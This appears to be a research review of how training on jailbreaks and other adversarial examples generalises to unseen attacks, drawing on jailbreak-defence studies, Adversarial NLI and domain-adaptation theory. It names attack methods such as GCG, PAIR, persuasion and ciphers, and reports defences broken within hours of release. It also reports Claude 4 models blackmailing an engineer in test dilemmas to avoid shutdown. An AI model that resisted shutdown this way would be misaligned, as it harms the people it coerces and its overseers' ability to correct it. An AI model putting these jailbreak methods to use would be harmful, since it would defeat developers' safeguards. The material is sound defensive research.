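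The same training substantially increased over-refusal, and the model answered only 75.5% of a set of harmless prompts that looked harmful. With a second method, which matched the model's internal activations on wrapped and plain requests, it answered 88.3% of them, but attacks still succeeded 38.1% of the time. Irpan and colleagues included no data to discourage over-refusal, and they expect that adding some would help. Few of their test prompts resembled ordinary use, so a typical user would see far fewer wrongful refusals.

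Other work found clear failures on unfamiliar attacks. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tuned Llama-3 to refuse three categories of harmful prompts that break off mid-sentence. Most of the categories left out of the training then became more effective against the model. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that defences which adjust a model's activations also fail on unseen jailbreaks when researchers fit them to a fixed set of attacks. It proposes simulating a jailbroken model's activations without using any known attack.

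### Size, quantity and variety

Larger models don't consistently transfer more of what they learn. After training on plain refusals, the 70B Llama model was more vulnerable than the 8B one to human-written jailbreaks and the pretended cipher, but less vulnerable to past-tense prompts and persuasion. After training on reasons, it was somewhat more resistant than the 8B model to persuasion and PAIR. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Wang and colleagues updated all the weights of the 8B model but trained only a small set of added weights for the 70B one.

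Howe and colleagues also found mixed results in the classifiers they tested. Larger models kept more of their protection when the attack string moved slightly, but smaller models gained more protection against GCG from training on strings of random tokens. The researchers suspect that the smaller models relied on simpler cues, so training with any unexpected text at the end of an input was enough to help them. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against GCG with twice as many search steps, though that is a stronger version of the same attack.

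More data of the same kind has helped some methods but not others. Wang and colleagues compared their full training set with a smaller one of 800 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, of the four jailbreak types they tested with both sets.

| Training data | 8B, plain refusals | 70B, plain refusals | 8B, reasons | 70B, reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
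| Smaller set | 57.9 | 76.6 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Full set | 61.4 | 69.1 | 16.3 | 15.3 |

When the models were trained on plain refusals, using six times as many harmful requests made the 8B model slightly more vulnerable on average and the 70B model slightly less. When the refusals included reasons, the additional requests improved both models, especially the larger one. This suggests that larger models and more training data can help if the examples teach something that applies to other attacks. Peng and colleagues also found that generating more imitations of each observed jailbreak made their filter much more effective, but only against strategies already in its training data.

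Variety has a better theoretical case than quantity, since a model that has seen many kinds of attack is more likely to have seen something like the next one. Wang and colleagues express part of this idea with a standard result about learning from one kind of data and testing on another. In simplified form,

test error ≤ training error + d + λ,

where d measures how differently the model represents the training and test inputs internally, and λ is error that no amount of training would remove. Refusal training can bring the first term close to zero by teaching the model to refuse plain requests. If the model represents jailbreaks very differently from plain requests, d stays large and the bound promises little. Varied training attacks could reduce d, as could a training method that leads the model to represent all harmful requests similarly. The formula only limits how bad the error can be,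 however, and doesn't predict that any particular mixture of attacks will work.

In the experiment by Obidov and colleagues, training on a mix of prompt types protected models less than training on human-crafted jailbreaks alone, when each training set had 15 harmful prompts. The average success rate across all nine types of test prompt was 3.4% after training on an equal mix of plain requests, human-crafted jailbreaks and GCG attacks, and 1.7% after training on only human-crafted jailbreaks. But the mix contained just five examples of each type, and some of its results look unstable. For example, DeepSeek was more vulnerable to human-crafted jailbreaks after training on the mix than after training on plain requests alone. With 60 harmful prompts in the mix, the average success rate fell to 1.0%, while over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 13.0%.

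Anthropic found a benefit from varying the setting of its training prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with reinforcement learning on chats in which most users made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak. They then added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions, leaving the users' messages, including the attacks, unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for answering the requests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 improved faster on tests that give an AI agent an opportunity to do something unethical. The effect was small but statistically significant.

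### Training on cases or on principles

The rest of *Teaching Claude Why* concerns failures that occur without a user trying to jailbreak the model. Anthropic had found that, in fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It then compared ways of training this behaviour out. All the training data was synthetic, and the tests measured the model's own actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about human-written jailbreaks. But they do address whether training on known failures carries over to unfamiliar ones.

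The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI never misbehaved. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers by giving the AI extra instructions to consider ethics and follow established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these answers, the AI more often explained why it was behaving well. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

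Training on examples similar to the test cases improved results on the test, particularly when the examples included reasons. It didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can remove the evidence of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

A very different dataset generalized better. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice, without facing the dilemmas itself or using any tools. About 3 million tokens of this advice data worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

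The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each one to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training, so the choice of situations can't explain the result by itself. The researchers believe the advice data teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

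This supports the finding by Wang and colleagues that training on reasons carries over to unfamiliar attacks better than training on bare refusals. But a capable model wrote the reasons in both studies, so neither shows whether reasons written by people would have the same advantage. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as vulnerability to one specific jailbreak. A developer who finds such a jailbreak has good reason to train on it at once, but not to expect much protection against others.

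### Could better training data be enough?

Some researchers doubt that the attacks in the training data are the main problem. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested 20 open models on the resulting 10,329 prompts, sampling ten answers to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts internally. When two models were very similar by this measure, a jailbreak's strength against one always predicted its success against the other well.

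The researchers then made some models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers, using only harmless requests. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training.

The imitation experiment is good evidence that some weaknesses come from a model's general behaviour, but better safety training might still fix them. If a model represents a jailbreak like a harmless request, refusals learned on harmful requests won't carry over to it, so the two explanations are compatible. Training that changes the representations might solve both problems. The low success rates of attacks on models trained with latent adversarial training or representation rerouting are some evidence for this, at least for fixed attacks.

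*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a contest in which an attacker combines several skills to hide a harmful intention and a defender tries to stop the attack. It finds that the attacker has inherent advantages in this contest. Training on each known technique separately would also leave most combinations untested, because just 30 techniques can form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

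### Evidence from deployed systems

People outside a company soon test its defences in ways its researchers did not. According to Peng and colleagues, attackers publicly broke representation rerouting within hours of its release. Attacks on it had success rates of 4% or less in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible because those tests used a fixed set of attacks. Such tests may reveal little about how well a new defence withstands people who can study it and change their methods.

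Public red-teaming contests invite many people to attack the same systems, often for prizes. They are a demanding test because attackers can adapt, combine techniques and learn from each other's successes. But a contest usually tests a finished product, which may include filters and account restrictions as well as a trained model. There is also no comparison model that had the same training without the human-written attacks. If few attackers succeed, we can't tell whether the reason was earlier red-team data, synthetic attacks, a better base model or a filter.

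System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often give refusal rates on jailbreak tests but rarely a full list of the attacks used in training. An attack family that is new to outside researchers may therefore have appeared in the model's training data. Keeping test prompts private, as MLCommons does, prevents developers from training on those exact prompts but not on others of the same type. OpenAI now uses automated attackers in training its production models, which makes the effect of human-written attacks harder to isolate.

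In the study by Wang and colleagues, human-written jailbreaks succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 45.5% against the 8B model they had trained on plain refusals. Meta's training could have taught its model to resist unfamiliar jailbreaks. But people had been sharing jailbreaks of this kind online, so Meta may have trained on some of those used in the study. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the training data.

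Anthropic's disclosures about two deployed models show how much the interpretation of a score can depend on whether the model was trained on scenarios resembling the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have blackmail rates at or near zero. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on synthetic scenarios resembling the blackmail test. In situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a difference that the blackmail rates alone gave no reason to expect. The models differ in other ways too, so the training scenarios may not explain the whole difference.

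## Competence or recognition as the explanation of the gains

A model that resists attacks better after training may have become better at the task, practised the particular phenomena that attackers favoured, or learned to recognise adversarial examples by their style. Several tests rule out style as the whole explanation. Most of the evidence best fits practice on particular phenomena, because the gains tend to stay close to what the training examples covered.

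### Three explanations and what they predict

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results on new tests.

| Test | Better at the task | Practised certain phenomena | Recognises the style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New attacks resembling the old ones | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Familiar phenomena in a different style | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Unfamiliar phenomena in the same style | Gain | Little or no gain | Gain |
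| Ordinary data from a new source | Gain | Depends on the overlap | No gain, or a loss |

Studies most often report the test in the first row, which can't distinguish between the explanations. The tests in the other rows can, at least in principle, but it is hard to change what an attack is about without also changing how it reads.

Recognising the style of an attack helps a model only if that style is correlated with the right answer. It was in Redwood's injury data, where attacks contained injuries far more often than ordinary text, and the researchers suspected that their classifier relied on "telltale signs". In NLI, knowing that someone wrote a hypothesis to fool a model doesn't reveal its label if the attacks are spread evenly over the three labels. To benefit from style, the model would need clues tied to particular labels, such as a phrase that attackers use mainly for contradictions.

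The explanations can all be partly true of the same model. Like the first, the second describes a real skill, and the two differ only in how much of the task the skill covers.

### A simple model of coverage

Suppose a model can fail in ten ways. If attackers put a share wᵢ of their effort into failure type i, and the model gets a share eᵢ of those attacks wrong, then

error under attack = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀.

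In an invented example, the error rate starts at 40% on each of ten types, and training cuts it to 10% on three of them and leaves the other seven unchanged.

| Attackers | Effort on the three improved types | Success before training | Success after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old attackers | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| Attackers who spread their effort evenly | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| Attackers who avoid the improved types | 0% | 40% | 40% |

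The same training therefore cuts successful attacks by 60%, by 22.5% or not at all, depending on who attacks. If the same total improvement had been spread over all ten types, the model would have an error rate of 31% on each type, and therefore against every kind of attacker. That broader training would score much worse in a test with the old attackers, although it protects better against people who change their methods.

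Some evidence suggests that real attackers shift their effort in this way. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert label all 3,200 development examples by the kinds of reasoning that determine the answer. Numerical reasoning mattered in 40.8% of examples in round one, 38.5% in round two and 20.3% in round three. Basic inferences, which include negation, comparisons and idioms, rose from 31.4% to 41.2% and then 50.2%.

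The change of texts in round three explains the fall in numerical reasoning better than attackers dropping a trick that no longer worked. Across all rounds, 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia passages involve numerical reasoning. That is about the average for the first two rounds, which used only Wikipedia, so the share for round three's Wikipedia passages must also have been close to 40%. The share for fiction, which round three introduced, was only 3.5%. The rise in basic inferences between the first two rounds is better evidence that attackers changed tactics, because the source of the passages stayed the same, though the target model changed from BERT to RoBERTa.

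The same labels show that retraining helped with more than numerical reasoning. A RoBERTa model trained on round one gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.19 on round two's numerical examples, and one trained on both rounds gave it 0.50. For the other four kinds of reasoning, the averages rose from between 0.16 and 0.21 to between 0.41 and 0.45. The round two examples were written to fool the first model, among others, so part of each rise is the usual recovery from a very low score. But that is true of all five kinds, and the numerical examples gained only somewhat more than the rest.

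### Why there is no general guarantee

No training set can guarantee good performance on arbitrary new inputs. Suppose a hate-speech classifier has never seen a certain emoji, which might be an insult or a friendly joke. The training data is the same in both cases, so whichever training method is used, it will produce the same classifier in both, and that classifier will be wrong in one of them.

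Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this. They consider a learner that has labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and study three assumptions:

- The training and test inputs are similar.
- Some classifier available to the learner does well on both.
- A given input has the same label probabilities in both, an assumption known as covariate shift.

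If either of the first two assumptions fails, the remaining ones can't guarantee success for any learner that lacks labelled test examples. In the emoji example, the second and third assumptions hold in both cases, but the first fails because the test inputs are unlike the training inputs.

In their randomised trial, Kaushik and colleagues apply this result to adversarial data collection. They point out that language researchers usually assume, without saying so, that each input has one right answer and that covariate shift holds, but these assumptions aren't enough.

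Reweighting the training data to resemble the test data does not always help either. Ben David and colleagues show that reweighting can help greatly on one problem and do great harm on another, even when the learner cannot tell the two apart. For instance, a developer who reweights the attacks to correct an unusual mix of question types would need labelled test questions to know whether the correction had worked.

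The theory allows for transfer, even frequent transfer. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) study when a classifier trained on one source should work on another. Pretraining may also supply some of the missing similarity, for example by teaching a model what an emoji means before anyone uses it in an attack. But in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, though much of it can be unlabelled examples of the new kind.

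Repeated rounds of attacks do not remove the need for similarity. The full bound that Shirali and colleagues prove for three rounds is of the order of

ε² + εd,

where ε is again each model's error on its training data and d measures how much the starting data differs from the examples of interest. If d is large, the guarantee is no better than the order of ε, which is where a single round began.

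More rounds can help if the organisers arrange them in layers. They run three rounds, combine the models by majority vote, collect the combined model's errors, and start again. Three such runs, or nine rounds, reduce the error to the order of ε³ when the starting data is similar enough. In the worst case, the error can't fall below ε³/2. When ε is 10%, that floor is 0.05%, compared with 0.125% for the simple design.

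Both results concern average error over a fixed collection of examples. An attacker who finds one of the remaining errors can use it every time, however low the average is. The theory also provides no guarantee for attacks outside the collection.

### Clues in the wording

On rounds two and three of Adversarial NLI, where chance accuracy is about 33%, a hypothesis-only model nearly matched the full RoBERTa using only clues in the wording. The table shows where those clues came from.

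| Training data | Text shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 62.0 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Both texts | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial NLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 51.9 |
| Adversarial NLI | Both texts | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 86.3 |
| All, including FEVER | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |
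| All, including FEVER | Both texts | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

As the method's supporters had hoped, the clues in ordinary data did not help a model handle the attacks. But the attacks contained their own clues, which a model could learn from the adversarial training data.

Nie and colleagues attribute the near-tie to the difficulty of the tests. To rule out poor training data as the cause, they trained RoBERTa on the 163,000 adversarial examples alone. It scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT did after training on 943,000 ordinary examples.

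RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, so this comparison makes the adversarial data look more effective than it is. The hypothesis-only version is more informative. It scored 51.9% on MultiNLI after the same training, so the full model must have used the premises to reach 86.3%. Adversarial data can evidently teach a model to do NLI on ordinary text.

That doesn't show how the model answers the attacks in rounds two and three, where it could rely on wording because it can't make the inferences. Equal scores don't prove that it does, since the two models might get different examples right, and the reported averages don't show which ones. A hypothesis-only test can rule out clues in the wording only if the score is at chance. Whatever the score, the test can't separate general competence from practice on certain phenomena.

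### Writers the model has not seen

Testing on new writers checks for a narrower kind of recognition, in which the model learns individual writers' habits. RoBERTa's smaller gain on new writers' examples and the BERT scores that Nie and colleagues report are both signs of this recognition.

The gap between BERT's scores on the whole test and on new writers' examples grew with each round of adversarial training data. The two scores differed by only 0.1 points before any adversarial training, but the whole-test score was 0.8 points higher after training on round one, 1.4 after two rounds and 4.2 after three. One would expect this if the model had picked up some writers' habits.

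Even so, BERT gained 26.4 points on the new writers' examples and 30.7 on the whole test, so individual habits can explain only a small part of its improvement. The new writers had the same instructions, interface and target models as everyone else. If those conditions produce a common style, or lead everyone to the same phenomena, this test won't detect it.

### Inoculation with a few examples

A failure on a challenge set could mean that the model is unable to learn something or that its training data lacked examples of it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, separate these by training the model on a few examples from the challenge set and testing it again on both the challenge set and its original test. They distinguish three outcomes:

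- The challenge score rises to nearly the original score, which stays high. The original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes. The model itself has a weakness that the new examples can't fix.
- The original score falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains clues that the other doesn't.

They applied this to the NLI stress tests, using models that predate BERT. Fine-tuning one of these models, ESIM, on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap on the negation and word-overlap tests without harming its performance on the original data. Fine-tuning barely helped with spelling errors, even in a version of ESIM that reads individual letters.

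These results support the coverage explanation. Training on adversarial data had barely improved RoBERTa's performance on negation or word overlap. But 100 examples of the right kind were enough to fix both problems in a much weaker model, so the problems were probably not too difficult for RoBERTa. The adversarial examples probably contained too little resembling the irrelevant phrases in those tests.

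The numerical test is weaker evidence of competence. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its performance on the original test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic so quickly, and found that three simple rules could score over 80%. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The antonym test is weaker still, because every example in it is a contradiction.

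These are the two stress tests on which adversarial data helped RoBERTa most. Three rules can achieve about the same score as RoBERTa's 80.6% on the numerical test, so that result is weaker evidence of numerical reasoning than it looks. But RoBERTa probably didn't learn those rules from the test's own development examples. If its tuning had included training on those examples, the version without adversarial data should also have done well, but it scored only 62.1%. The attacks must have taught RoBERTa something useful about numbers, though that could include a tendency to choose certain labels.

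Liu and colleagues tested question answering on passages to which a program had added a misleading sentence. Fine-tuning the BiDAF model on 400 of these closed about 60% of the gap between its scores on ordinary and altered passages but lowered its score on the ordinary ones. The misleading sentence always came last, so BiDAF had probably learned to ignore the end of the passage.

Stronger models can show the same pattern. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence* (2021), a study of reasoning about tables, RoBERTa fine-tuned on 100 to 300 altered examples improved on the altered tests but got worse on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the same risk of overfitting to quirks of a challenge set and proposes changes to the method for question answering.

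### Edited examples

Another approach is to build training data in which superficial clues shouldn't predict the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to reverse a text's label while changing as little of the text as possible, such as by turning a negative film review into a positive one. The original and edited versions share most of their words, which makes it harder for a model to rely on irrelevant ones. This is not adversarial data collection, because the crowdworkers had no model to fool.

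The method transferred well for film reviews. The researchers trained BERT either on 1,700 reviews and their edited versions or on 3,400 unedited reviews. The model trained with the edited versions was more accurate on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), Twitter messages (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

They also tested whether a model could recognise the edits. BERT told edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where chance was 50%. On the NLI examples it scored 64.8% and 69.7%, close to the 66.7% it would get by always choosing the larger class. A model could therefore recognise an edited review and treat it differently. But the reviews from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp contained no such edits, so recognition can't explain the gains there.

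The method did less well in NLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared a combined set of 8,300 original and edited examples from the same project with 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. RoBERTa did no better on MultiNLI when trained on the combined set, and it did worse on the negation stress test than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Small edits repeat a lot of text, and the combined set had only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

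Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation for the conflict in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They sorted the NLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit.

| Type of edit tested | Ordinary data | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
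| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word replacement | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertion | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacement | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantifier | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletion | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements improved accuracy on word replacements but lowered it on all five other types of attack. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacement, a broader category, transferred better to other types. Since the amount of data was the same throughout, these results are direct evidence for the recognition explanation.

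A simple linear model may explain why training on one type of edit can do harm. Suppose several features of a text determine its label, but the edits change only some of them. The other features stay the same when the label flips, so the model learns to ignore them. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, the model has a larger error than if it had never seen the edits. This figure depends on the assumptions of the linear model, so it shouldn't be taken as a threshold for real data.

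With the number of training examples held at 1,400, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI. Beyond about 2,000 examples, however, ordinary data gave higher accuracy than edited data, probably because new edits repeated familiar types while new ordinary examples brought in other features. This could explain why Huang and colleagues saw no benefit with 8,300 examples. The effect also depended on the model. With the full edited set, BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI, against 59.7% with ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0%, against 73.8%.

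The edits also introduced new clues. Joshi and He found that hypotheses containing a negation were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. In their experiments, training on the edited data lowered accuracy on the negation stress test from 57.5% to 49.6%.

The result was milder on yes-or-no questions, where training on word replacements raised accuracy on every other type of edit, by 9.8 points for quantifiers and 1.7 for negation. Training on one type of edit can therefore improve accuracy on others, but how much it helps depends on the task.

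Training on edited data can also help more on tests that resemble that data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compared human edits of film reviews with edits written by a program. Models trained on the human edits did better on tests made of human edits, perhaps because the training and test data were so similar, while models trained on the program's edits did better on most out-of-domain tests.

### Evidence from inside chat models

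Two recent studies of jailbreaks bear on this question, although neither was designed to separate the three explanations. The attention-head defence by Obidov and colleagues resisted most jailbreaks from a fixed set after training on plain harmful requests. That version's training included no attacks, so it can't have learned their style. Training on human-crafted jailbreaks added a small benefit, which any of the three explanations could account for.

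Angell and colleagues traced some weaknesses to how a model represents text in general. Learning to recognise known attacks would leave those weaknesses in place.

Researchers could test this more directly by finding a pattern of internal activity that separates attacks from ordinary prompts, suppressing it, and attacking the model again. If the protection disappeared, the model was probably relying on recognition. The researchers would need to include harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, because otherwise the pattern might represent harmful intent, which a competent model should detect.
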